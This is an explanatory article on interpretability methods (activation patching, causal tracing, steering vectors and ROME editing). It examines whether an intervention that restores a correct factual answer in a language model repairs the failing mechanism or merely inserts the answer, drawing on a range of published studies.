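# Interventions that insert the correct answer instead of repairing the failing mechanism

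## How patching and steering are used to diagnose a factual error

Large language models sometimes give wrong answers to factual questions, including questions they answer correctly when someone words the prompt differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, use experiments to look for the cause of such errors. In activation patching, they record a model's internal state during a run that ends in the correct answer, copy a piece of that state into a run that goes wrong, and check whether the correct answer returns. Steering adds a fixed vector to the internal state instead of overwriting it. With either technique, if changing the state at one place restores the correct answer, researchers infer that the place probably had something to do with the error. How much more a restored answer can prove depends largely on what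 the inserted state contained.

### What happens inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The model writes its answer one token at a time, either by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

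Nearly all such models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information between positions, so that the vector at one token can draw on the vectors at earlier tokens (never later ones). The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small feed-forward network that processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes a contribution and adds it:

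h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the contribution from attention, and m(l) is the contribution from the MLP. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives this rule for the GPT family. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses it for two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

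Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum at each position. That output stays available to later layers unless a later contribution cancels it. The model predicts the next token from only the vector at the last position after the last layer, so a fact about a name in the middle of the prompt can influence the answer only if attention carries it to the last position.

Hochman and colleagues summarise earlier research as a rough three-stage account of how models recall facts. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", early attention layers first gather the pieces of the name into its last token. MLPs then add attributes of Merkel at that position. Finally, the last token of the prompt, which by now carries the relation ("mother tongue"), retrieves the matching attribute from the name's last token, and the model outputs "German". In their own experiments,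 however, the layers a fact needed were often scattered, and for most facts they examined, a second set of layers could do the same job.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a three-run procedure for finding which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. One of their example prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

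1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store the state at every token and every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt names and will probably answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, the subject stays noisy, but at one chosen token and layer the researchers overwrite the state with the one they stored from the clean run. All later computation proceeds without further interference.

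The donor state is the copied state, and the failing run is the run that receives it. A corrupted run is one kind of failing run. The researchers repeat the third step for each token and layer to map where a clean state helps most.

The total effect measures how much harm the noise did. It is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state measures how much of that harm is undone by restoring that state alone. It is the probability of the correct answer with the state restored minus its probability in the corrupted run.

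The results depend on how the text is corrupted. Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a Gaussian distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and ran each text with ten noise samples. Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.47%. Noise a third as strong lowered the probability very little, which left little for a patch to restore.

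Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler alternative, swapping the subject for a similar one. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which is also an ordinary sentence with a definite answer, Rome. When they patched groups of neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping, so the size of a restoration effect depends partly on how the researcher corrupted the input. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that normal text never produces and disrupts some of its internal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a different task, about names in a sentence, and they don't claim that the noise-based results are illusory.

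The choice of prompts also determines what a patch can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the Italian version of the sentence locates where the model represents the language of the prompt. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the states involved in processing the landmark and recalling its location. Patching between two prompts cannot reveal what they have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a place.

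### Measuring recovery

Raw probabilities are hard to compare across facts, because a model may be 90% sure of one answer and 20% sure of another. Researchers therefore often divide the gain from the patch by the gap it had to close:

recovery = (patched − failing) / (clean − failing)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 80% in the clean run, 10% in the failing run and 45% after a patch. The total effect is 70 percentage points, the indirect effect is 35, and the recovery is 35/70, or one half. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the probability unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean-run probability. Recovery can also be below 0, if the patch lowers the probability further, or above 1, if it raises the probability past its clean-run value.

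Zhang and Nanda recommend using the logit difference in the formula instead of a probability. This is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one, "Paris" minus "Rome" in the example above. It changes more smoothly than probability, which barely moves near 0 and 1 and changes sharply in between. But it can mislead when diagnosing errors, because a failing run usually puts a lot of weight on the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a patch simply damages the model and flattens its preferences, the wrong answer's logit will fall and the logit difference will rise as if the model had got better at the question. They advise checking the two answers separately.

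The prediction depends only on the final vector at the last position, so copying that vector from the clean run reproduces the clean prediction exactly, whatever went wrong earlier. Meng and colleagues note that this is expected. A recovery score of 1 at this site therefore provides no information about the error.

### Two directions of patching

A researcher can also copy a state from the corrupted run into the clean one to see whether the correct answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from clean to corrupted tests whether the patched state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from corrupted to clean tests whether the clean state at that site is necessary to keep it.

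Restoring a component in a corrupted run and breaking it in a clean run often give different results. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if components A and B both work. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back, because B is still broken, but breaking A alone in a clean run is enough to lose it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A in the corrupted run brings the answer back, while breaking A in the clean run changes nothing, because B is still working. This second arrangement is plausible, since Hochman and colleagues found duplicate routes for most of their facts.

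Heimersheim and Nanda's other example is a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Copying the neuron's clean output into the corrupted run restores "Prize", even though the head still copies the wrong word and both embeddings are still wrong. The patch works because the neuron's clean output already reflects the correct upstream computation from the clean run.

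In a real model, too, a layer 20 state from the clean run depends on what every earlier layer computed in that run. A successful patch there shows that the remaining layers can reach the right answer from that state, but it does not show which earlier step went wrong.

A failed patch is also ambiguous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, describes patching as a test of whether the clean state carries the information that the corrupted run lost. It also lists reasons why a relevant state might show no effect: the state may not fit its new context, several circuits may do the same work, or the behaviour may depend on something spread over many states.

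### Steering vectors

Patching overwrites a state with one from a particular run. Steering adds the same vector to every run. The usual recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, for example prompts on which a model behaves as desired and prompts on which it does not. The researcher runs both sets, records the state at one layer and one token position, averages within each set and subtracts:

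v = (average state on the desired set) − (average state on the other set)

When the model later processes a new prompt, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream, scaled by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, compute the vector by averaging the differences within matched pairs of prompts, which gives the same result. In their main tests, they set α to 0.8 and added the vector about three quarters of the way through the model.

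*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares several variants of the recipe. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs, and Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of selected attention heads along a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) explains that averaging over hundreds of varied pairs reduces noise, so the vector captures the intended behaviour more precisely. Averaging tends to cancel the quirks of individual prompts and keeps whatever the desired set shares and the other set lacks. If the prompts in the desired set happened to share an answer, averaging would keep that answer too.

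Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, applied the method to real factual errors. They asked Llama-3.2-3B factual questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered only 21.3% correctly. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to show which tokens that state already favours. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the model never produced it in the target language. The model was better at translation when asked outright, getting 56.1% of the same answers right. So they averaged its states on translation prompts, subtracted its average state on factual questions, and added the difference to the layer-21 state at the last token of each question. When the English answer was right, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.56% to 67.74%.

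### Corrupted runs and natural failures

The errors in Lu and colleagues' study differ from those in causal tracing, where the researcher causes the error by adding noise to a phrase such as "The Space Needle", so its cause is known. Causal tracing also includes a clean run of the same prompt, which shows that the model can recall the fact.

In a natural failure, the model errs on an intact prompt. The fact may be missing from its weights, stored but not retrieved, or retrieved but lost before the output. There may also be no clean run to copy from, because a model under greedy decoding normally produces the same states and the same wrong answer every time it is given the same prompt. The recovery formula then has no obvious clean value for its denominator, which is one reason studies of natural failures tend to report the share of wrong answers that become correct after the intervention.

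Researchers have found several ways around the missing clean run, and each gives them a somewhat different kind of donor.

One option is to take the donor state from another prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two prompts for the same question, one that asks for only the answer and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. It copies hidden states from the reasoning into the last position of the answer-only prompt. Decoding is greedy, so any change in the answer must come from the patch. Some of these states can restore the correct answer even when the reasoning they come from ends in a wrong one.

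Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, took the donor state from the failing run itself. They studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", using cases where the model could name both the performer of "Imagine" and the spouse of John Lennon but failed on the combined question. They suspected that the model often worked out "John Lennon" only after the layers that could have supplied the spouse. So they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, which let the model run the layers in between again. Some choice of layers produced the right answer for up to 66% of the failures. Because that choice could differ from question to question, the figure is an upper limit on what one fixed patch could achieve.

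A third approach uses sampling to get clean and failing runs of the same prompt. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, drew 20 answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for each of 61 prompts. On 27 of them, the model gave at least two correct and two false answers. Another 13 prompts produced only false answers, so they had no correct run to use as a donor. Copying a state from a correct run into a false one corrected the answer in at most 33.3% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 10.4% for simply sampling again. The reverse patch corrupted a correct answer in up to 87.5% of trials. The experiment is small, with 24 trials per layer. The timing of the patches is another limitation. The paired runs are identical until the model samples its first token, and the main patches come one step later. By then the donor run has already produced the first word of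 a correct answer, and the donor state comes from that word's position.

Patching can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes running two related models on the same input and passing the donor state from one to the other.

In all these experiments, changing the internal state of a model that gave a wrong answer can restore the right one. The cause may be mechanism repair, in which the intervention corrected a faulty step and the model then retrieved the answer itself. It may instead be answer insertion, in which the donor state or steering vector already contained the answer and the later layers only read it out. A third possibility is a disturbance effect, in which the intervention suppressed the wrong answer and almost any change of similar size would have allowed the right one to emerge.

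## The case that a restored answer shows a repaired mechanism

The case for mechanism repair is strongest in causal tracing, where the researcher knows what went wrong. Suppose the researcher adds noise to the name "The Space Needle", and patching in a clean state at the end of the name restores the answer "Seattle". The obvious explanation is that the patch restored the landmark's identity and the model then recalled its city in the usual way.

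Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up the subject's properties and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the last token. If they are right, a patch made before the lookup restores only its input, and the model does the lookup itself.

### The early site and the late site

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Meng and colleagues found that restoring clean states raised that probability most at two sites: an early one at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, and a late one at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers.

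| Clean values copied in | Position | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream state, layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last prompt token | about 8.0 |

They called the late site, which is close to the output, "unsurprising" and based their claim on the early one. The early site is many layers and often several tokens away from the output, so the model could still use the restored state in further computation.

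The gap between MLPs and attention at the early site supports the idea that recall happens in the MLPs. But Meng and colleagues had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once to see this gap, because restoring one MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The 8.7 points come from restoring a single state, but that state already contains everything the layers below added to it.

Even at its peak, the early site accounts for slightly less than half of the 18.6 points. The share may be smaller, because an appendix gives the average probability after the layer-15 patch as 15.0%, up from 8.47%, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points. The last subject token also isn't always the important one. When the fact is the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive states are at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters.

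The overall pattern has held up well. Meng and colleagues found it in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found both sites again in newer models, including LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also regard the late site as expected.

### What the subject's state can know about the question

The best argument for repair at the early site relies on the fact that tokens in models like GPT-2 can't draw on later tokens. "The Space Needle is in downtown" and "The Space Needle opened in the year" begin with the same words, so the model computes the same states for "Needle" in both, at every layer. Those states can't reflect whether the rest of the sentence will call for a city or a year. After a patch at "Needle", the failing run still has to process "is in downtown", determine that the sentence needs a city, and select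 Seattle from whatever the patched state contains about the Space Needle.

This argument requires the subject to come first. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the words that set the question precede the name, so the state at "Merkel" can already reflect the question and might contain little besides "German". Meng and colleagues drew their 1,000 facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built that includes prompts of this kind, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Their averages probably mix the two orders, so splitting the facts by word order would be a useful check.

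Even when the subject comes first, its state may contain "Seattle" alongside other properties of the landmark, since researchers can often read such properties out of a subject's state. The later layers would then only have to select the answer, without looking it up. Whether restoring the state counts as a repair depends on which step failed. If the noise prevented the lookup, a donor state that already contains the lookup's results bypasses that step without repairing it.

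Park and Jo's main experiments used masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words. Every token in these models can attend to every other, including later ones, so the subject's state can take the question into account even when the subject comes first. The early site still appeared at the last subject token, mostly in the MLPs, although it was weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models. An early site can therefore arise without the left-to-right restriction, and finding one is not in itself evidence that the model computed the donor state before it had access to the question. That conclusion has to come from the architecture and the wording of the prompt.

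### Freezing the later MLPs

Meng and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests more directly whether the model does any recalling after the patch.

1. They ran the corrupted prompt and stored the output of every MLP at the subject token they wanted to test.
2. They ran the corrupted prompt again and restored the clean state at one layer of that token, as in ordinary causal tracing.
3. In the later layers, they replaced each MLP's output at that token with the stored corrupted output, so that the MLPs could not respond to the clean state. Attention continued to work normally.
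4. They compared the recovery with that of the same patch without the third step.

They repeated this for each layer, and then did the whole comparison again with attention frozen instead of the MLPs.

When the MLPs were frozen, patching in clean states from the lowest layers no longer helped restore the answer. These states identify the subject, but the middle MLPs seem necessary to get from the subject to the answer. This is good evidence that the model still has to compute the answer after the patch, as we would expect if the patch repaired the mechanism.

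States from higher layers restored the answer almost as well when the MLPs were frozen, so they seem to have already contained what the MLPs would have added. That fits answer insertion better than repair, since the clean run had recalled the answer and the failing run received the result. Meng and colleagues put the start of the shift to states that depend little on the MLPs at about layer 18. The strongest single state is slightly earlier, at layer 15, so it may contain some of the MLPs' work and still depend on them for the rest.

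However, the model computed the frozen outputs from a damaged name, so they may push it towards a wrong answer. A clean state inserted at a low layer has more of these outputs added to it than one inserted at a high layer, so it might lose more of its effect even if the MLPs had nothing left to recall. Freezing attention produced no similar pattern, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because attention at this token contributed little in the first place.

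### Editing the weights at the early site

If the middle MLPs store facts about the subject, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method they developed to replace one fact at a time, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values:

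Wk = v

The key k represents the subject. To find it, they run the model on several short texts that end with the subject's name and average the MLP's internal activations at the last token. The value v should represent the new fact. They find it by gradient descent, searching for the vector z that minimises

L(z) = −log P(new answer | prompt, MLP output = z) + D(z)

The first term is small when replacing the MLP's output with z makes the new answer likely. The second, D(z), measures how much the replacement changes the model's predictions for "[subject] is a", and penalizing this change discourages wider changes to the subject. ROME then makes a small update to W so that the key produces the new value, while changing other stored pairs as little as possible.

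Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one for 22.2% of 7,500 false facts. After editing, it did so in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For questions about similar subjects, it still gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before. Edits generalised best when made at the last subject token around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the MLPs' largest effect.

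Some of the generated text suggests that later layers used the inserted fact rather than just repeating a word. After the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St. Peter's Basilica. When Meng and colleagues edited late attention weights instead, the model repeated "Rome" for the original prompt but did not apply the change to other wordings.

These results show that the early site is a good place to insert a fact. They are weaker evidence that the original fact was there, because ROME searches for a value vector that makes the model give the target answer, which is itself a form of answer insertion. An answer inserted at the early site can reach the output whether or not the original fact was there.

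### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results predict editing success for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the recovery from restoring five neighbouring MLP layers and kept the largest value at any token. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect.

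The tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between them was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to what the layer already explained.

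This test is less sensitive than it could be because ROME's average score was above 96% at every edited layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing procedures and four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer usually explained less, and the tracing effect still added no more than 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came when they fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, which is the task most like causal tracing.

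The two groups' findings are compatible. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and at that level both tracing and editing favour early-to-middle MLPs. Hase and colleagues showed that the agreement disappears for individual facts, which is the level that matters for diagnosing a particular error. They interpret tracing as showing where representations carry factual information, and editing as showing where a change to the weights will alter the model's output. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't reject the tracing results, but a successful edit can no longer confirm them.

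Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when they tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. They selected 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers, where probes could best tell true from false answers. Adding standard steering vectors worked far better at these heads than at random ones, which looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special. This advantage largely disappeared once they optimised the intervention for each set of heads. Random sets then often did as well as the selected heads, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling a single fact, so the result may not carry over directly. But ROME's value vector is also optimised,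 so a good enough search may succeed at many places there too.

The most direct reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing selects the wrong components. Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) distinguished methods that choose components only by their effect on the output, including causal tracing, from a method that looks for the lookup step itself. On a dataset of athletes and their sports, they used probes to find the layers where information about the sport rapidly builds up. They then fine-tuned either the MLPs in those layers or the components that causal tracing selected, to replace each athlete's sport with a wrong one.

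Edits to the lookup MLPs lasted better than edits guided by causal tracing. To test whether the old facts were gone, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the old knowledge came back after the causal tracing edits, compared with about 20% after the lookup MLP edits. After the causal tracing edits, probes could also still identify the original sport in early layers almost perfectly.

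This supports part of the repair case, because there does seem to be a distinct lookup step and it matters where one intervenes. But it also makes a restored output weaker evidence of a repaired lookup. Guo and colleagues argue that output-based methods favour components that extract a fact and format it as an answer, and a patch can restore those components without changing the lookup.

### Recent diagnoses based on recovery

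Researchers still infer what broke from what a patch restores. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, did so for natural failures in vision-language models, which combine a language model with an image encoder. They asked 14 such models factual questions about entities that the models had correctly identified in pictures. Eleven did worse than their underlying language models did when the question named the entity in text. They proposed that the affected models recognise the entity only in the middle layers, after the early MLPs that would have recalled facts about it.

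To test this, they used 100 questions for each of three models, all questions that the language model answered correctly and the vision-language model got wrong. They copied the language model's early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the vision-language model, at a position they chose with a score that favoured the language model's answer. This recovered 35% of the gap on average, compared with 16% at random positions. They concluded that the early MLP outputs were "a core missing piece".

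The timing explanation has independent support. Probes could identify the pictured entity well only from the middle-to-late layers of the three affected models, but could do so from early layers in two models that had lost little or no accuracy. The patching result is less clear, because if early MLPs output facts about an entity, as the explanation assumes, the donor values already contain recalled facts and replace the lookup that never happened. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used on two-step questions, tests timing more cleanly because it copies only the model's own later states into earlier layers. It recovered 13%, slightly less than patching at random positions, although a different choice of layers might have done better.

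Some 2026 studies rely on patches much closer to the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies errors in which a model mixes up pairings stated earlier in its prompt. The paper copies clean attention and MLP outputs into failing runs and measures how far the correct answer recovers its lead. Late attention layers restored the correct pairing, while late MLPs damaged it, and the paper diagnoses a routing failure. Repeating the pairings every 128 tokens also raised one model's accuracy from 0% to 99.8%. This result shows that the model could do the task, but the repetition also places the answer closer to the question. The paper's design includes controls with irrelevant or wrong reminders, but it reports results only for correct ones.

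In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied audio models that forget a background sound from the start of a conversation. When the models answered wrongly after a long conversation, a probe in a deep layer could still identify the sound 48% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers concluded that the information survives in a form the output layers can't use. They based this on the probes and on a comparison of internal states from failed and successful runs, then tried changing internal states and attention as a proof of concept. If a change made close to the output restores the answer, that does not by itself confirm the diagnosis, because inserting the name of the sound there would have the same effect.

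Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, draw a narrower conclusion from patches near the output. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a token through a few of many small networks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44 of 48, at the last position, raised the logit of the true answer relative to a false one by 0.901. Restoring one expert's contribution raised it by 0.463, while using that expert's contribution from a different fact changed it by −0.032. In a second model, Mixtral, the expert they had selected did no better than the others active in its layer, so they could not attribute the combined patch's success to that expert. They treat recovery as a measure of restored preference and do not claim to have found where either model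 stores the fact. Their caution suits such a late patch, because the donor may already favour the true answer by layer 44.

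## The case that the patched state delivers the answer

Copying the final-layer state at the last position from a clean run always gives a recovery of 1, whatever went wrong earlier. The patch must be inserting the answer, because no layers remain that could retrieve it.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used this guaranteed recovery as a sanity check. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a 24-layer network that carries a running memory forward instead of using attention, on two tasks: tracking whether a binary string has so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then paired sequences that had different correct labels at the same position and copied the state at that position from one to the other. Copying the state after the last layer gave a recovery of 1.000 on both tasks. Copying it one layer earlier still gave 0.975 and 0.984, even though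 the last layer was processing the corrupted sequence at every other position. The copied state had probably settled the label by then. Neither task involves stored facts, but much the same applies to a language model that is one layer away from writing "Seattle".

### A broken lookup with full recovery

A toy model of the problem represents the Space Needle as the vector (1, 0) and Fenway Park as (0, 1). A lookup step multiplies the landmark's vector by a 2 × 2 matrix to produce the final state. The first number in that state is the logit of "Seattle" and the second is the logit of "Boston".

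In a healthy copy of the model, the lookup matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), so the Space Needle gives (3, 0) and the model answers "Seattle". In a damaged copy, the rows are (0, 0) and (2, 3), so the Space Needle gives (0, 2) and the model answers "Boston". The table uses the healthy copy as the clean run and the damaged copy as the failing run.

| Run | Subject state | Lookup output | Final state | "Seattle" logit minus "Boston" logit | Recovery |
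|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy copy | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Damaged copy | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | −2 | 0 |
| Damaged copy, final state patched | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Damaged copy, subject state patched | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | −2 | 0 |

Patching the final state gives a recovery of (3 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 1 and raises the probability of "Seattle" from 12% to 95%. The lookup still outputs (0, 2), and without the patch the model answers "Boston" again. Patching the subject state has no effect because that state was already correct.

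Suppose the lookup works, but noise has turned the Space Needle's vector into (0, 1). The model again answers "Boston". This time a patch at either site gives a recovery of 1, but only the subject patch makes the model perform the lookup. The final-state patch gives a recovery of 1 for both faults, so we can't use its score to tell them apart.

### Where the answer first appears

A real model has many sites between these two extremes, and what we can conclude from a patch depends on whether the answer has already reached the patched site. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the answer's arrival in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 correctly completed prompts per model.

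They first blocked the last position from attending to selected tokens over several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the question first and the information about the subject later.

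They then used the output layer to translate each attention contribution at the last position into tokens. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top token in at least one layer's contribution, mostly in the upper layers. A donor state taken from the last position above such a layer already contains the answer, so a successful patch there is barely more informative than one at the final layer.

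In lower layers, a state at the last position may contain the question but not the answer. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that in XGLM, a multilingual model, the last token's state first encodes the relation, such as "capital of", and then the language of the answer. After that, the model applies both to the subject to get the answer. If a patch from the relation stage restores a correct answer, the model has probably recalled it itself.

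### Answers in the subject's state

The subject's state could contain the answer even when the question comes later in the prompt and so can't affect that state. This would happen if the model loads many facts about the subject before it reads the question.

Geva and colleagues found that the state at the last subject token carries information about the subject. They applied the output layer to this state, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was 4.1% for the average of the subject's initial embeddings in GPT-2 XL. When the subject was Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "football" and "quarterback". Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at this position cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs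 in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

A word that appears in an article about Joe Montana is not necessarily the answer to any particular question. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, ran a stricter test. For each of 47 relations, such as "plays the instrument", they looked for one linear map that converts a subject's state s into the final state o from which GPT-J outputs the answer:

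o ≈ βWs + b

W is a matrix of derivatives describing how small changes in s affect o, and b is a constant vector. Hernandez and colleagues averaged both over eight example subjects. β scales W up, because they found that W alone underestimated the changes in o. They then applied the map to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched GPT-J's prediction.

The match rate was above 60% for almost half of the relations. For these, a fixed formula can usually replace everything the model does between the subject's state and the answer. The formula did much worse on the initial embeddings, so the early layers must add most of the information it uses. But no linear method tested got above 6% for company CEOs, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly.

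Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The linear map matched the model's prediction 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They also built a general readout from the prompt "[name] is known for", without using the relation being tested. Across 28 relations, the linear map tended to work better when this readout ranked the model's answers higher (correlation 0.74). This suggests the map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state.

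A high match rate can also be misleading. When asked which university a person attended, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with the token "University" for 54 of 91 people. Since the test compares only first tokens, a map could score well without identifying any university.

The risk that a patch at the subject inserts the answer therefore varies from fact to fact. If a patch at "France" restores "Paris", the donor state may well have supplied the capital. The donor state is less likely to have supplied the answer when a patch at a company's name restores its CEO, although it might contain the CEO's name in a form that no linear map can extract.

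The depth of the patched state is also consistent with this case. For the sport a person plays, the linear map worked from layer 7 of GPT-J's 28 layers, a quarter of the way through. The strongest early site in causal tracing was layer 15 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, almost a third of the way through. The models differ, but answers could plausibly be available at that site. This would also fit Meng and colleagues' finding that states from somewhat higher layers restored the answer without help from the later MLPs.

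Hochman and colleagues directly measured when a model can stop processing the subject. They copied the subject's state from one layer into all later layers and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the answer. That layer averaged 4.61 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But most of their prompts put the relation before the subject, so the subject's state could already be specific to the question.

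That state was also often not enough by itself. When the later layers kept it but the earlier layers received the states of a different subject, LLaMA lost the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Later tokens apparently also use information that attention collected from the subject at earlier layers, so a patch at one layer can fail even when the donor state contains the answer.

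### Selecting the right attribute is still work

A defender of the repair reading can reply that even when a state contains many attributes, the model still has to select the right one as the answer. Geva and colleagues provide some support for this. When attention extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the subject's state was 999.5, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and attention moved it to first place. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL, the weights of an attention head themselves linked the subject to the answer, so part of the knowledge may enter after the subject's state is complete.

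The rank probably exaggerates how much work remains, because it comes from applying the output layer to the subject's state, and that layer is trained to read final states. Hernandez and colleagues found that this direct reading matched GPT-J's predictions far less often than their fitted map did. An answer that a simple transformation would recover can still rank 999th because it is in a different format.

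Their editing experiment supports this explanation. They used the map in reverse to change a subject's state so that GPT-J would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. This worked about as well as replacing the whole state with the other subject's state. Writing the answer at the subject's position in the output layer's format worked less well. A donor state can thus deliver an answer at the subject's position, but later layers still have to convert it into the output format.

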